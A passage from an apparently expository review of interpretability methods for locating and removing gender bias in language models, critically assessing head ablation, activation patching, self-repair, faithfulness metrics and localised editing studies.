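| 3 at random | 1.36 | 4.13 |
| All 45 with positive scores | 1.21 | 5.75 |
| 45 at random | 1.46 | 5.80 |

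Masking the top three heads lowered the SEAT score by about 10%. Masking the other 42 did not lower the score further and made the model noticeably worse at predicting text.

Yang and colleagues used SEAT both to choose the heads and to test the result, so they repeated the masking with a second metric, which most later studies have not done. This metric measures how much more BERT associates a word with "she" than with "he" when it fills in a blank in a sentence, after correcting for how likely each pronoun is anyway. The results were mixed. Masking the top 15 heads reduced the association between gender and maths or arts from 1.23 to 0.71. The score for career and family started at 1.39, never fell below 1.23, and rose to 1.57 when all 45 heads were masked. The selected heads seem to affect some gender associations, but this second test had no random heads for comparison.

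### Heads that are active in unfair answers

In *Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) asked eight models questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. On average, 51.8% of the answers were unfair when the models had to answer directly, compared with 9.4% when they reasoned step by step. They based DiffHeads on this difference, and hypothesised that certain heads generate bias in direct answers and stay inactive during reasoning.

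The method has three steps:

1. The model answers each question in both styles, and another language model labels every answer fair or unfair. Refusing to choose a group is fair, and choosing one is unfair.
2. Each head gets a score for the fair answers and another for the unfair ones.
3. The heads that rank high for unfair answers but not for fair ones have their output set to zero.

The score of a head is

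S = average over the answer's tokens of [max(0, output of the head · v)]²

where v is an average vector for the answer's own tokens. A head scores high if its output points in the direction of the answer that the model gave. The scores are then standardised within each layer.

Masking the selected heads greatly lowered the share of unfair direct answers, from 57.9% to 28.5% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 31.7% to 10.8% in Qwen 2.5 7B. Masking random heads instead resulted in shares of 68.1% and 27.7%. The method also lowered Llama's accuracy from 58.8% to 52.1% on a test of general knowledge and from 86.3% to 82.1% on mathematics. Qwen lost about two percentage points on each. Han and colleagues therefore go too far in claiming that the method does not harm the model's other abilities.

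Their evidence for dormancy also seems to contradict it. In a preliminary test on Qwen's last layer, masking the heads linked to unfair answers changed the unfairness score by up to 18 points for direct answers and by up to 60 for step-by-step ones. If the heads were dormant during reasoning, masking them should have had less effect on the step-by-step answers.

A more basic problem is that the labels mostly depend on whether the model chose a group. In one example, the judge marks an answer as unfair because the model reported that women are more likely to take on caregiving roles. The selected heads could therefore be ones that help the model give any direct answer.

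### Length, prompt or fairness?

In *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, Alam (2026) tested DiffHeads on the same two models and easily reproduced the difference in behaviour. Qwen gave unfair answers 80.0% of the time when answering directly and 22.5% when reasoning. Llama's rates were 77.8% and 16.7%.

Answers that choose a group tend to be shorter than refusals. To test whether length could explain the head scores, Alam ignored the fairness labels, divided the same answers into long and short ones, and compared each head's scores for the two sets. The resulting map of heads correlated with the bias map at −0.950 in Qwen and −0.768 in Llama. The correlation is negative because the heads that score high for unfair answers score low for long ones. Four other checks also suggested that the bias map showed answer length rather than bias.

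An experiment then showed that this explanation was wrong. Alam gave Qwen the same 60 questions with four prompts: the two original ones, one that asked for a detailed explanation and one that asked for a single short sentence. This produced long unfair answers and short fair ones, which had been rare. The ten selected heads stayed the same throughout. Within each prompt, their score had these correlations:

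| Prompt | With answer length | With the unfair label |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | −0.68 | 0.78 |
| Step by step | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Detailed explanation | −0.28 | 0.39 |
| One short sentence | −0.03 | 0.73 |

With the short-sentence prompt, answers averaged ten tokens and length explained only 1% of the variance in the score. This is weak evidence against length as the explanation, because length could hardly vary among such short answers. The score still followed the label when all answers were short, which is better evidence. Scores were also high for the shortest and longest kinds of answer, and low for the detailed explanations in between.

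The choice among four prompts explained 64% of the variance in the score. Length and label together explained 52%. The prompts differ in wording, format and position of the instruction, so the experiment doesn't show which of these matters.

The strong correlation with the label does not show that the heads carry bias either. With the short-sentence prompt, the label matched whether the answer named one of the groups in 59 of 60 answers (a correlation of 0.95). Part of this match is true by definition, since an answer can only count as unfair if it names a group. The rest arises because 12 of the 13 fair answers named no group, as short refusals tend to say things like "not determined by gender". A head that only copies "men" from the question into the answer would therefore get the same high score as a head that carries a stereotype about men.

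Alam writes in the abstract that label, length and group words coincide within any fixed prompt. But the 0.95 comes from the short-sentence prompt alone, where length did not coincide with the label. A long refusal can easily name both groups, so the overlap is probably weaker for other prompts.

### Ablating the selected heads

Han and colleagues don't specify which layer's vectors they use to build v. Alam therefore tried building it from the final layer and from the same layer as the head. Alam selected ten heads per model with each version, and in Qwen the two sets shared only two heads. The tests used 80 new questions. Before ablation, 76.2% of Qwen's classifiable answers and 70.8% of Llama's were unfair.

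| Model | Source of v | Change in unfair share (points) | Unfair to fair | Fair to unfair | Unclassifiable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Final layer | +1.3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen | Same layer | +11.1 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Llama | Same layer | +8.6 | 3 | 11 | 7 |
| Llama | Final layer | −12.7 | – | – | 25 |

In the first three cases, ablating the supposed bias heads left the answers about as unfair as before or made them more unfair. Alam excludes the fourth case, an apparent success, as broken output because 25 of the 80 answers were neither a choice nor a refusal. Of the 55 classifiable answers, 32 (58%) were unfair. Counting the other 25 as "not unfair" would have lowered the share to 40%.

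It is less certain that this output was broken. An automatic check for repeated words and similar faults flagged only one of the 80 answers, but the check misses many kinds of error. An earlier test on Qwen is a clearer example. Ablating one random set of heads turned 19 unfair answers into apparently fair ones, but 14 of the 19 contained faults such as "the the north". When Alam dropped all faulty answers, the improvement disappeared.

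For comparison, Alam drew ten random sets of heads per model, taking each head from the same layer as one of the selected heads. Among the usable sets, the unfair share ranged from 64.1% to 100% in Qwen and from 60.3% to 88.6% in Llama. Comparison with a single random set, a common control in this literature, could therefore make almost any selected set look good or bad.

Two of the random sets of heads in Qwen significantly reduced unfairness. One changed nine unfair answers to fair and the other changed eight. Neither changed any fair answers to unfair, and almost none of the output was unclassifiable. The abstract's claim that no tested set of heads reduces unfairness therefore holds only for the sets chosen by score. The two random sets also show that the experiment could have detected an improvement if the selected heads had produced one.

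As a positive control, Alam ablated the heads that scored high for fair answers but not for unfair ones. This turned eight refusals into choices in Qwen and 13 in Llama, and no choices into refusals. Choosing the heads with the other reading of v gave similar results. The combined p-value is 2.7 × 10⁻⁵, but it comes from a comparison with no change, not with ablating other heads. In Qwen, three of the random sets removed 12 to 19 refusals, so removing eight is unremarkable. The control raised the unfair share beyond the range of the random sets only in Llama.

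### How much weight the audit can bear

The audit is a preprint by a single author, who also did all the human labelling used to check the automatic labels. It ran both models in 4-bit precision, which stores their weights less exactly, and did not test whether this affects the head scores. It selected heads using 60 questions, while Han and colleagues collected 2,516, but this difference may matter less than it seems because Han and colleagues' own timing test selected heads from only 100 answers. The limit on answer length is also unclear, because the audit gives a limit of 128 tokens per answer for all experiments but reports an average of 384 for step-by-step answers in the experiment on length.

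A bigger uncertainty is that the audit may not have tested the same method. Han and colleagues leave v open, do not say how many heads they selected, and give an equation for the selection that does not match their description of it. Alam could not rule out that a third reading of the method would lead to different heads. Han and colleagues also report larger reductions, 29 percentage points in Llama and 21 in Qwen, than any of the audit's random sets produced. Broken output is unlikely to explain all of these reductions, since the masked models still solved most of the mathematics problems. The audit gives good reason to doubt that the heads carry bias, but it doesn't establish that the original reductions were spurious.

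Not all of its findings apply to other head scores. Answer length can be a confounder only if the model writes free answers, so it does not affect the results of Yang and colleagues, who compare vectors for fixed word lists. Random sets of heads matter for any study that ablates heads, although results may vary less between sets on other metrics. Yang and colleagues report one result for three random heads. Without knowing how much results vary between random sets, it is hard to judge whether a fall in SEAT from 1.35 to 1.21 is unusual.

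Alam argues that the overlap between label and group word also affects studies that use matched prompts, because the prompts differ only in the group word. The researcher changes that word deliberately, so its effect on the output is real and measurable. But it is still unclear which property of the word causes the effect, as with the swap of "nurse" for "man".

### Separating a stereotype from other reasons for a pronoun

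One solution is to use prompts in which different explanations predict different outputs. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, study whether models keep using the pronoun that a text has given someone. A prompt might first refer to a technician as "they", then mention a customer as "she", and end with "The technician said that", followed by a gap. There are three possible reasons for the pronoun that the model picks:

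- Entity binding, in which the model connects the technician with the stated pronoun, predicts "they".
- Recency, in which it repeats the last pronoun, predicts "she".
- Stereotype, in which it uses its association with the occupation, predicts "he".

They built three sets of 14,400 prompt pairs. In each set, two of the three explanations predict the same pronoun and the third predicts a different one. For example, if the text calls the technician "she" and mentions nobody else, binding and recency both predict "she", while the stereotype predicts "he".

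To find where a model represents each of these, they used Boundless Distributed Alignment Search. It resembles patching, but transfers only part of a vector. If b and s are the residual stream vectors at the same layer in two runs, the patched vector is

R⁻¹ [(1 − M) · Rb + M · Rs]

R is a rotation that expresses the vectors in new coordinates, and M marks which coordinates to copy from the second run. Training adjusts both to make the patched model give the pronoun that the hypothesis predicts. The score is the share of cases in which it does.

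In six models, the best layer for each explanation scored between 0.60 and 1.00, so changing part of a single vector can often produce the predicted pronoun. Trinley and colleagues then applied each trained rotation to the other sets of prompts. Recency was distinct from the other two explanations. In Gemma 2 9B, its rotation scored 0.99 on the prompts that isolate recency and 0 on those that isolate the stereotype. Binding and stereotype were much harder to separate. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the rotation trained for binding scored 0.94 on the prompts meant to isolate the stereotype, higher than the stereotype rotation's own 0.81. The results support calling only recency separable, although Trinley and colleagues say all three are.

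They also report that a combination of the three explains 91 to 99.5% of model behaviour. This comes from a small formula fitted to ten models' probabilities for "he", "she" and "they":

score of a pronoun = w₁ (if binding predicts it) + w₂ (if recency does) + w₃ (if the stereotype does)

The weights for recency and stereotype can differ between pronouns. The percentage is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, rather than the share of predictions that the formula gets right. It is high even for poor predictions. If a model gives the three pronouns 60, 20 and 20%, a formula that always predicts a third for each would score about 95%. With binding alone, the fitted formula still scores between 70 and 98%. Leaving out the stereotype lowers the score by less than six percentage points in every model, and by less than one in several.

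Trinley and colleagues looked for the heads involved and proposed two competing routes. One retrieves the occupation together with its pronoun, and the other copies the most recent pronoun as a word. Ablating 11 heads on the first route lowered the accuracy of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, from 94% to 16%, while ablating 11 random heads lowered it by only 7 points. In Llama 3.1 8B, ablating the selected heads had no more effect than ablating random ones. Ablating heads on the second route raised accuracy in Llama and Qwen, as expected if the two routes compete. In Qwen, ablating a single head raised it from 46% to 90%.

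The way they chose the heads makes the two labels less certain. To find the first route, they patched between two prompts that contain the same sentences in a different order. The technician is "he" in both, so a head that carries only the link between the technician and "he" would have much the same output in each, and patching it would change little. The large drop in accuracy shows that the selected heads affect the choice of pronoun, but not that they do so by retrieving the pair.

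Trinley and colleagues also conclude that stereotypes travel along the first route. They infer this from the overlap between the binding and stereotype rotations, but their ablations measure only whether the model reuses a pronoun from the text. A more direct test would be to ablate the same heads on prompts that give the technician no pronoun and see whether the preference for "he" disappears.

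## When does patching or removing a component mislead?

In Llama 3.1 8B, Trinley and colleagues ablated the heads they had linked to pronoun choice, and the effect was no larger than that of ablating random heads. Those heads may not matter in that model, or other heads may supply the same information. A single ablation can't distinguish these explanations, but running the experiment in the other direction often helps.

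### Restoring and corrupting

Restoring, or denoising, puts a head's clean value into the run on the corrupted prompt and tests whether that value is enough to bring the behaviour back. Corrupting, or noising, puts the head's corrupted value into the run on the clean prompt and tests whether the behaviour needs the clean value. *How to use and interpret activation patching* uses two small cases to show that these tests are not symmetric.

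Suppose heads A and B both respond to "nurse", and a later component can raise the logit difference between "she" and "he" from 0 to 2. In the OR case, the component does this if either head signals a female association, while in the AND case it needs both signals. Neither head gives the signal on the corrupted prompt, which has "carpenter" instead.

| Experiment | Logit difference, OR | Logit difference, AND |
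|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 2 | 2 |
| Clean run with A corrupted | 2 | 0 |
| Clean run with A and B corrupted | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted run | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted run with A restored | 2 | 0 |
| Corrupted run with A and B restored | 2 | 2 |

Corrupting one head at a time finds both heads when the bias needs both (the AND case) and neither when either is enough (the OR case). Restoring one head at a time does the reverse. Someone who only corrupts heads could therefore conclude that A doesn't carry the gender stereotype, when corrupting A had no effect only because B carries it too. Running both tests exposes the mistake. So does patching pairs of heads, although GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs.

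*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves the same for edges and adds a third case, in which contributions add up and either test finds all of them. It also shows that the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness contains every edge of an AND gate but only one edge of each OR gate. Such a circuit could reproduce a model's entire gender bias using head A alone. Removing A from the model would leave the bias intact, because head B, which the circuit omits, would still produce it.

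Restoring a component also gives little information about where an association comes from, because the component's clean value reflects everything that came before it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* gives the example of a head that copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to the two words together and promotes "Prize". Corrupting finds the head, the neuron and both words, while restoring finds only the neuron. Similarly, restoring a late head's value from the nurse sentence may bring back "she" even though an early MLP layer supplied the association. Corrupting the earlier components, or only the paths from them into the head, would show the MLP layer's role.

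An informal experiment posted on a forum in 2026 shows how far the two tests can diverge in a real model. Qwen1.5-1.8B was given a list of four fruits, then three of them again, and had to name the missing one. The answer was "Mango" on the clean prompt and "Orange" on the corrupted one, and the logit difference between the two words was 9.35 on the clean prompt and −10.72 on the corrupted one. Restoring the clean attention output of layer 12 in the corrupted run recovered 79.9% of that gap. But setting the same output to zero in the clean run left 92.6% of the logit difference in place. In the corrupted run, this ablation moved the logit difference to 0.08, which made the two words almost equally likely.

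The write-up explains this as redundancy, in which other routes supply the answer on the clean prompt but fail on the corrupted one. That may be right, but the corrupted prompt is an equally valid puzzle, and the model solved it. Without layer 12's attention, the logit difference is about 8.7 on one prompt and 0.1 on the other, so the rest of the model favours "Mango" overall. "Mango" may be the default answer, perhaps because it comes last in the list, with layer 12 needed only to choose a different word, but one pair of prompts is not enough to tell.

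A default of this kind could easily mislead a study of gender. If a model predicts "he" unless something makes "she" more likely, a head that carries the gender associated with a profession will look unnecessary when ablated after "carpenter" but essential after "nurse". Repeating the ablation on professions associated with men and with women would reveal the problem.

The experiment also contains something close to the AND case. Restoring either of two heads in layer 12 alone recovered 17.2% of the gap, but restoring both together recovered 74.8%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining patching with ablation, path patching, new families of prompts and control patches of unrelated activations.

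### When later components make up for the loss

Unlike the two heads in the OR case, which are always active, the backup heads in the name-completion circuit do much of their work only after the Name Movers are removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports similar behaviour for whole layers. When the researchers ablated one attention layer, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, so the models can't have learned it from having units switched off at random. The compensation offset about 70% of the ablation's effect, so part of that effect was still visible.

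Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single heads on ordinary text. They define it as

self-repair = change in the correct word's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 directly to the logit of the correct word, but ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text revealed self-repair for many heads in later layers, across several model families and sizes. The measurements used a million tokens for most models. Self-repair was incomplete on average and varied enormously between tokens. Sometimes the model even predicted the correct word better after the ablation.

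One cause is the final layer normalisation, which most studies treat as a technicality. If S is the scale that it divides by before the ablation and S′ the scale afterwards, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · original logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

Ablating a head usually shortens the final vector, so normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything that remains. Suppose the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′, the ratio of the divisor before ablation to the divisor after, is 1.02. The logit then falls by 0.31 rather than 0.5.

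Rushing and Nanda's summary attributes roughly 30% of self-repair to normalisation, but the underlying measurement is a share of the head's direct effect, so it is unclear what the 30% refers to. They warn that the figure is only a rough indication. Self-repair through normalisation probably affects studies of bias less, because they tend to use a logit difference. Rescaling by 2% adds 0.2 to a logit of 10, but only 0.04 to the logit difference of 2.0 in the nurse example.

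Another cause is that some neurons in later MLP layers partly cancel what a head writes. If a head adds x to a logit and a neuron that responds to the head subtracts 0.7x, ablating the head removes both contributions, and the logit falls by only 0.3x. In Llama-7B, the most important such neuron, one of 11,008 in its layer, offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. Different neurons seem to do this on different prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important for more than 16% of tokens.

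Ablation may not mislead at all in this second case. It shows the head's net effect in an ordinary run, which was 0.3x, while the direct effect of x overstates it.

Self-repair can make a head that carries the gender stereotype look unimportant, because ablating the head hardly reduces the preference for "she". Researchers can detect this by comparing the head's direct effect with the change after ablation, or by repeating the ablation with all later components and the normalisation held at their original values. If the two results differ a lot, later parts of the model are responding to the ablation, and ablating them together with the head shows how much of the bias they supply. Rushing and Nanda are less worried about circuit searches, which only need to separate important heads from unimportant ones. The important heads usually stand out clearly enough that partial repair doesn't hide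 them.

They also suggest that backup heads may not be backups. On general text, these heads sometimes copy names without any ablation, and they start doing so in the name task if they receive the input that the Name Movers normally get. Each head may copy a name if no earlier head has done so. This wouldn't explain everything, since the heads that detect repeated text do not seem to have such substitutes.

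### Is it repair at all?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that later components already counteract a component's signal in an ordinary run, in proportion to its strength. Removing the signal also removes this opposition, which can look as if the later components are compensating for the loss, even though they are not reacting to the ablation in any special way. An ordinary ablation compares only the states with and without the component, so it can't distinguish a proportional response from one that switches on when the component is removed. To tell the two apart, Ahmad et al. changed the signal in steps.

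For a pair of prompts, such as a true statement and a false version of it, let m be the average of a component's two values and Δ the second value minus the first. They set the component to

m − (λ/2) · Δ

At λ = 1 this is the component's normal value, at λ = 0 it is halfway between the two, and at λ = −1 it is the value from the other prompt. At each step they measured how much a later component supports the correct answer, and fitted a line:

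contribution = own + γ · λ

If γ is negative, the later component works against the signal, and the paper calls it a counterweight. If γ is positive, the component passes the signal on.

They tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57% of the preference for the correct answer. They varied these neurons and studied 81 later components, mostly single neurons. The slope differed reliably from zero for 68 of them and was negative for 52. For example, the fitted contribution of one neuron in Mistral's last layer was −0.79 in the ordinary run, −0.39 at λ = 0 and about zero at λ = −1. An ordinary ablation would have shown only that this neuron became more favourable to the correct answer.

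Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the name-completion circuit, varying Name Movers 9.6 and 9.9. Of the ten heads they studied in the two layers above, seven responded linearly, all with negative slopes. The slope was −0.89 for Negative Name Mover 10.7 and between −0.02 and −0.13 for the other six, five of which are backup heads.

The evidence for an exactly straight line is weaker than the paper's word "law" suggests. Straight lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 explained 65 to 91% of the variance at λ = ½ and −½, depending on the model, but a slightly curved line predicted those values considerably better, according to the paper's appendix. The response also levels off beyond λ = −1. Still, the results make a sudden switch unlikely for most of the components tested.

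The results are also more compatible with backups than the argument implies. For another Mistral neuron, own is 0.095 and γ is −0.093. Its contribution is therefore 0.002 in the ordinary run, which is almost nothing, and 0.095 once half of the signal has been replaced. That is how a backup would behave, even if the neuron depended on the earlier neurons all along. Ahmad and colleagues also say they cannot rule out components that become active only after an ablation. Their main experiments cover a single task and components chosen because they promote or suppress words related to truth.

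If gender works similarly, a head that seems to compensate for the loss of a stereotype may routinely suppress it. One could test this by interpolating in several steps between an earlier head's values after "nurse" and after "carpenter", and plotting what the later heads contribute at each step.

### What replaces the missing value?

On the same scale, common forms of ablation remove very different amounts of a signal. Suppose a neuron has the value 5 on a true statement and 1 on the false version. Setting it to zero in the true run gives λ = −1.5, which overshoots the value for the false statement. Replacing it with the average of the two values gives λ = 0. Replacing it with its value on a randomly chosen true or false statement gives λ near 1 about half the time, which changes little, and near −1 otherwise.

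In real data, the average is not always a mild replacement. Ahmad and colleagues placed it on the scale for the two Name Movers, and it fell outside −1 to 1 for 8% of prompt pairs with head 9.9 and 40% with head 9.6.

The replacement also determines which question an ablation answers. Suppose that a head adds 1.0 to the logit difference between "she" and "he" after "nurse", −2.0 after "carpenter" and −1.0 on average over all professions. Ablating the head in the nurse sentence gives these results:

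| Replacement | Change in logit difference | What the head's value is compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −1.0 | No output at all |
| Average over professions | −2.0 | A typical profession |
| Value after "carpenter" | −3.0 | One particular profession |

Suppose another head adds −1.0 after every profession. Only zero ablation will find it, because the other two methods replace −1.0 with −1.0. Whether this head carries a stereotype depends on the definition. It makes the model favour "he" in general, but it does not associate any particular job with a gender.

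Zero ablation also has a problem, because zero is an arbitrary value that a component may never take in practice. Conmy and colleagues cite an argument that averages have the same problem and that one should use values from real prompts instead. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, note that there is still no consensus on which replacement to use. A simple check is to repeat the ablation with all three. If the results differ, the reason may be a constant contribution like that of the second head.

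### How much faithfulness scores move

Faithfulness scores have the same problems because they depend on what replaces everything outside the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, tested existing circuits with several reasonable variations of the procedure. Wang and colleagues reported a score of 87% for their name-completion circuit, but it rises above 100% or falls below 0% under other variations.

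The original test replaced whole heads with averages, separately at each token position. Replacing edges instead gives substantially higher scores. Using values from single prompts instead of averages generally lowers the score, as does ignoring token positions. Averaging over more prompts raises it. Miller and colleagues are most concerned that the version closest to the original hypothesis, which replaces edges at specific positions, has a median score well over 100%.

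A clear example is a circuit for recalling whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When Miller and colleagues replaced the activations outside the circuit with values from a prompt about an athlete in another sport, the circuit never favoured the correct sport, although guessing would be right a third of the time. It did much better when they used average values instead. The values from the other prompt promote a wrong answer, so they are not a neutral replacement. The researchers who found the circuit were looking for where recall happens, so this result does not refute their claim. A gender circuit could similarly score badly on the nurse sentence because everything outside it carries values from "carpenter" and promotes "he".

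The score also depends on whether one averages before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences for two professions are 4.0 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 0.3. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 80%. Calculating a percentage for each profession and then averaging gives 188%. In the name task, the second method also gave substantially higher scores than the first, which Wang and colleagues had used. Some single prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. Professions with almost no gender bias would cause the same problem.

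These choices can change which circuit is correct, as well as the score. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer whose weights come from a known program. One of its edges carries only the positions of the tokens. Setting the edge to zero destroys that information, so the edge belongs in the circuit. Replacing its value with one from another prompt changes nothing, because the positions are the same, so the edge can be left out. Conmy and colleagues had judged three search methods against the first circuit, and none recovered it fully. All three recovered the second circuit perfectly, after being adapted where necessary to work on edges.

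Researchers who claim that certain heads account for 87% of a gender stereotype therefore need to state what they replaced the other heads with, at which positions, and how they averaged the scores. Repeating the test with another replacement and reporting the scores for each profession would show whether the figure depends on these choices.

### Patching part of a vector

Most experiments replace a component's entire output, but Trinley and colleagues replaced only part of a vector, along directions that they found by training. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how this can create an effect that does not reflect the model's normal computation. A small network with three hidden units is enough to show it. Suppose that the input x is 1 for "nurse" and −1 for "carpenter", and that

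h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 2h₂ + h₃

In ordinary runs, h₃ alone determines the output. The value of h₁ changes with the profession but doesn't affect the output, while h₂ could affect it but is always zero. If we patch from the carpenter run into the nurse run along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally, the hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (0, −1, 1), and the output flips from 1 to −1, exactly as if we had patched h₃. The difference in h₁ between the two runs has pushed h₂ to a value that it never takes in an ordinary run, which activates a dormant pathway to the output.

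A search for a direction that flips the pronoun could find this one. A researcher might then conclude that h₁ and h₂ carry the gender stereotype, although the network does not use them. The paper proposes removing the part of the direction that cannot affect the output, then patching again. That leaves h₂, and patching it alone does nothing because it is zero in both runs, so the original effect was an illusion. Researchers can also compare how much the two parts vary across prompts, since a dormant part hardly varies.

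Ahmad and colleagues mention that other researchers dispute the claim that such illusions undermine this kind of patching. The toy network shows one reason the test can be hard to apply. The output depends only on 2h₂ + h₃, so raising h₂ by 1 while lowering h₃ by 2 also has no effect. If we remove both h₁ and this combination from the direction, the remainder is proportional to (0, 2, 1), and patching along it flips the output completely. The same direction can therefore pass or fail the test, depending on what counts as disconnected.

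A simpler check is to patch the full values of the units involved. Giving h₁ and h₂ their carpenter values changes the hidden units to (−1, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1. Suppose that in a language model, patching along a direction within a few heads changes "she" to "he", but patching the entire outputs of those heads does not. Then the heads probably do not carry the stereotype in ordinary runs.

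## Does knowing where bias sits help to remove it?

Researchers often present tracing as a step towards repair. If early MLP layers associate "nurse" with women, for example, those layers seem a natural place to edit. Cai and colleagues edited them and reduced gender bias, but their success doesn't show that those layers store the association. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used facts instead of bias to test whether an edit works better at the layers where causal tracing finds the fact.

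### Tracing a fact and editing it

They used GPT-J and 652 facts that it completes correctly. Their main editing method was ROME, which Meng and colleagues had designed on the basis of their tracing results. ROME changes one matrix in one MLP layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer, for example that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. Hase and colleagues scored each edit as

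rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the false answer. An edit that raises this probability from 2% to 99% scores 0.99. They edited nine layers in turn and compared the score at each layer with the tracing effect there, which is the share of the lost probability that returns when one restores five neighbouring MLP layers.

At layer 6, where ROME edits to GPT-J are usually made, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so edits worked very slightly worse for facts with a stronger tracing effect. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

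These figures overstate the result somewhat. ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Most of the 94.7% presumably comes from the difference between the last layer and the others.

But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals. One of these goals, making the model less likely to give the true answer, is the closest of the five to removing a stereotype. Across all combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. This left much more for tracing to explain, but the tracing effect never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most clearly when they fine-tuned the model to give the true answer despite noise on the subject, the same noise that tracing uses. Even then, always editing an early to middle layer would have worked better than following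 the tracing results.

They offer two explanations. The first is that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so. Because each layer adds to the residual stream, a strong enough change in one layer can override what five or ten others contribute. The second is that tracing finds where the model carries information during a run, while editing depends on where a change to the weights has the desired effect. A successful edit is therefore little evidence that the edited layer held the information before the edit.

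Tracing did help Meng and colleagues in a coarser way. It led them to the MLP layers at the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. Hase and colleagues studied only two models, of up to 6 billion parameters, and only short factual prompts. An edit to reduce bias has to work for many professions and sentences at once, so the location may matter more or less than it does for single facts.

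### Fine-tuning ten heads

Chintam and colleagues tested the practical value of location for gender bias in GPT-2 small. They looked for the heads that bring gender information to the last word of Vig's profession sentences, using three methods:

- mediation analysis, keeping the ten heads with the largest separate effects
- ACDC, which selects edges, from which they took the heads
- a learned mask like that of De Cao and colleagues, but with activations from a second sentence instead of trained values

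Five heads appeared in the top ten of all three methods, while three random sets of ten would almost never share even one. Most of the heads are in the last four layers. Vig and colleagues had found heads in the middle layers instead, and Chintam and colleagues attribute this difference to the different sentences used in that experiment.

They then fine-tuned only the selected heads on about 26,000 natural sentences with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. For comparison, they separately fine-tuned ten heads that no method had selected, larger parts of the model, and the whole model on the same sentences. They repeated each run with five random seeds.

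Each bias score below is the share of cases in which the model prefers the stereotypical version, so 0.5 means no preference. CrowS-Pairs is a set of sentence pairs covering gender stereotypes beyond occupations.

| Parts fine-tuned | CrowS-Pairs | WinoBias | Professions | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.84 | – |
| Whole model | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 44.2% |
| All attention layers | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 19.1% |
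| Last four attention layers | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 12.6% |
| Ten heads from the mask | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 17.5% |
| Ten heads from mediation | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 16.6% |
| Ten random heads | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 17.0% |

On CrowS-Pairs, knowing where bias sits seems to help. Targeting the heads from the mask lowered the score from 0.58 to 0.55, while targeting random heads left it unchanged. This is the more demanding test, because the researchers had not used CrowS-Pairs to find the heads.

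On WinoBias, by contrast, the whole model and the last four attention layers improved most, and only their improvements were statistically significant. The random heads did slightly better than the chosen ones. On the professions dataset, which was used for the search, the chosen heads and the last four layers both did slightly better than the random heads. A score of 0.81 means that the model still preferred the stereotypical pronoun in about four out of five sentences.

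Chintam and colleagues conclude that narrow interventions reduce bias with minimal damage to language modelling. The damage was indeed much smaller than from fine-tuning the whole model, but choosing the right heads had nothing to do with it, since random heads raised perplexity by about as much. Accuracy on BLiMP, a test of grammar, likewise fell by 3.0% with random heads and by 2.4 to 3.0% with chosen ones. The smaller damage seems to come mainly from changing fewer parameters. (That can't be the full explanation, because the last four layers contain 48 heads and raised perplexity least of all.)

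Knowing roughly where the bias sits may have helped here. The last four attention layers contain most of the heads that the searches found, and fine-tuning those four layers worked much better on WinoBias than fine-tuning all twelve. Fine-tuning four early or middle layers would have shown whether the layers' position mattered or only their number.

The comparison between heads is less certain because the significance tests compare each fine-tuned model with the original GPT-2, not with the random heads. Random sets can also differ a lot from each other, as Alam's failed attempt to reproduce the DiffHeads results showed, so it would be better to test several. The results for the ACDC heads are also identical to those for the mediation heads on all seven measures. This seems likely to be a copying error, because the two sets are different: five of the mask's heads are in both sets, but exactly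 one is in only one of them.

### Removing heads, or only part of them

Earlier work tried to reduce bias by deleting heads. Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-Aware Structured Pruning in Transformers*, removed each head in turn and measured how bias and perplexity changed. They protected the heads that the model needed most for predicting text, usually 30% of the total, and then pruned the remaining heads that contributed most to bias. This lowered gender bias by 8% in Llama 2 and by 19 to 39.5% in five smaller or similarly sized models, from DistilGPT-2 to GPT-J.

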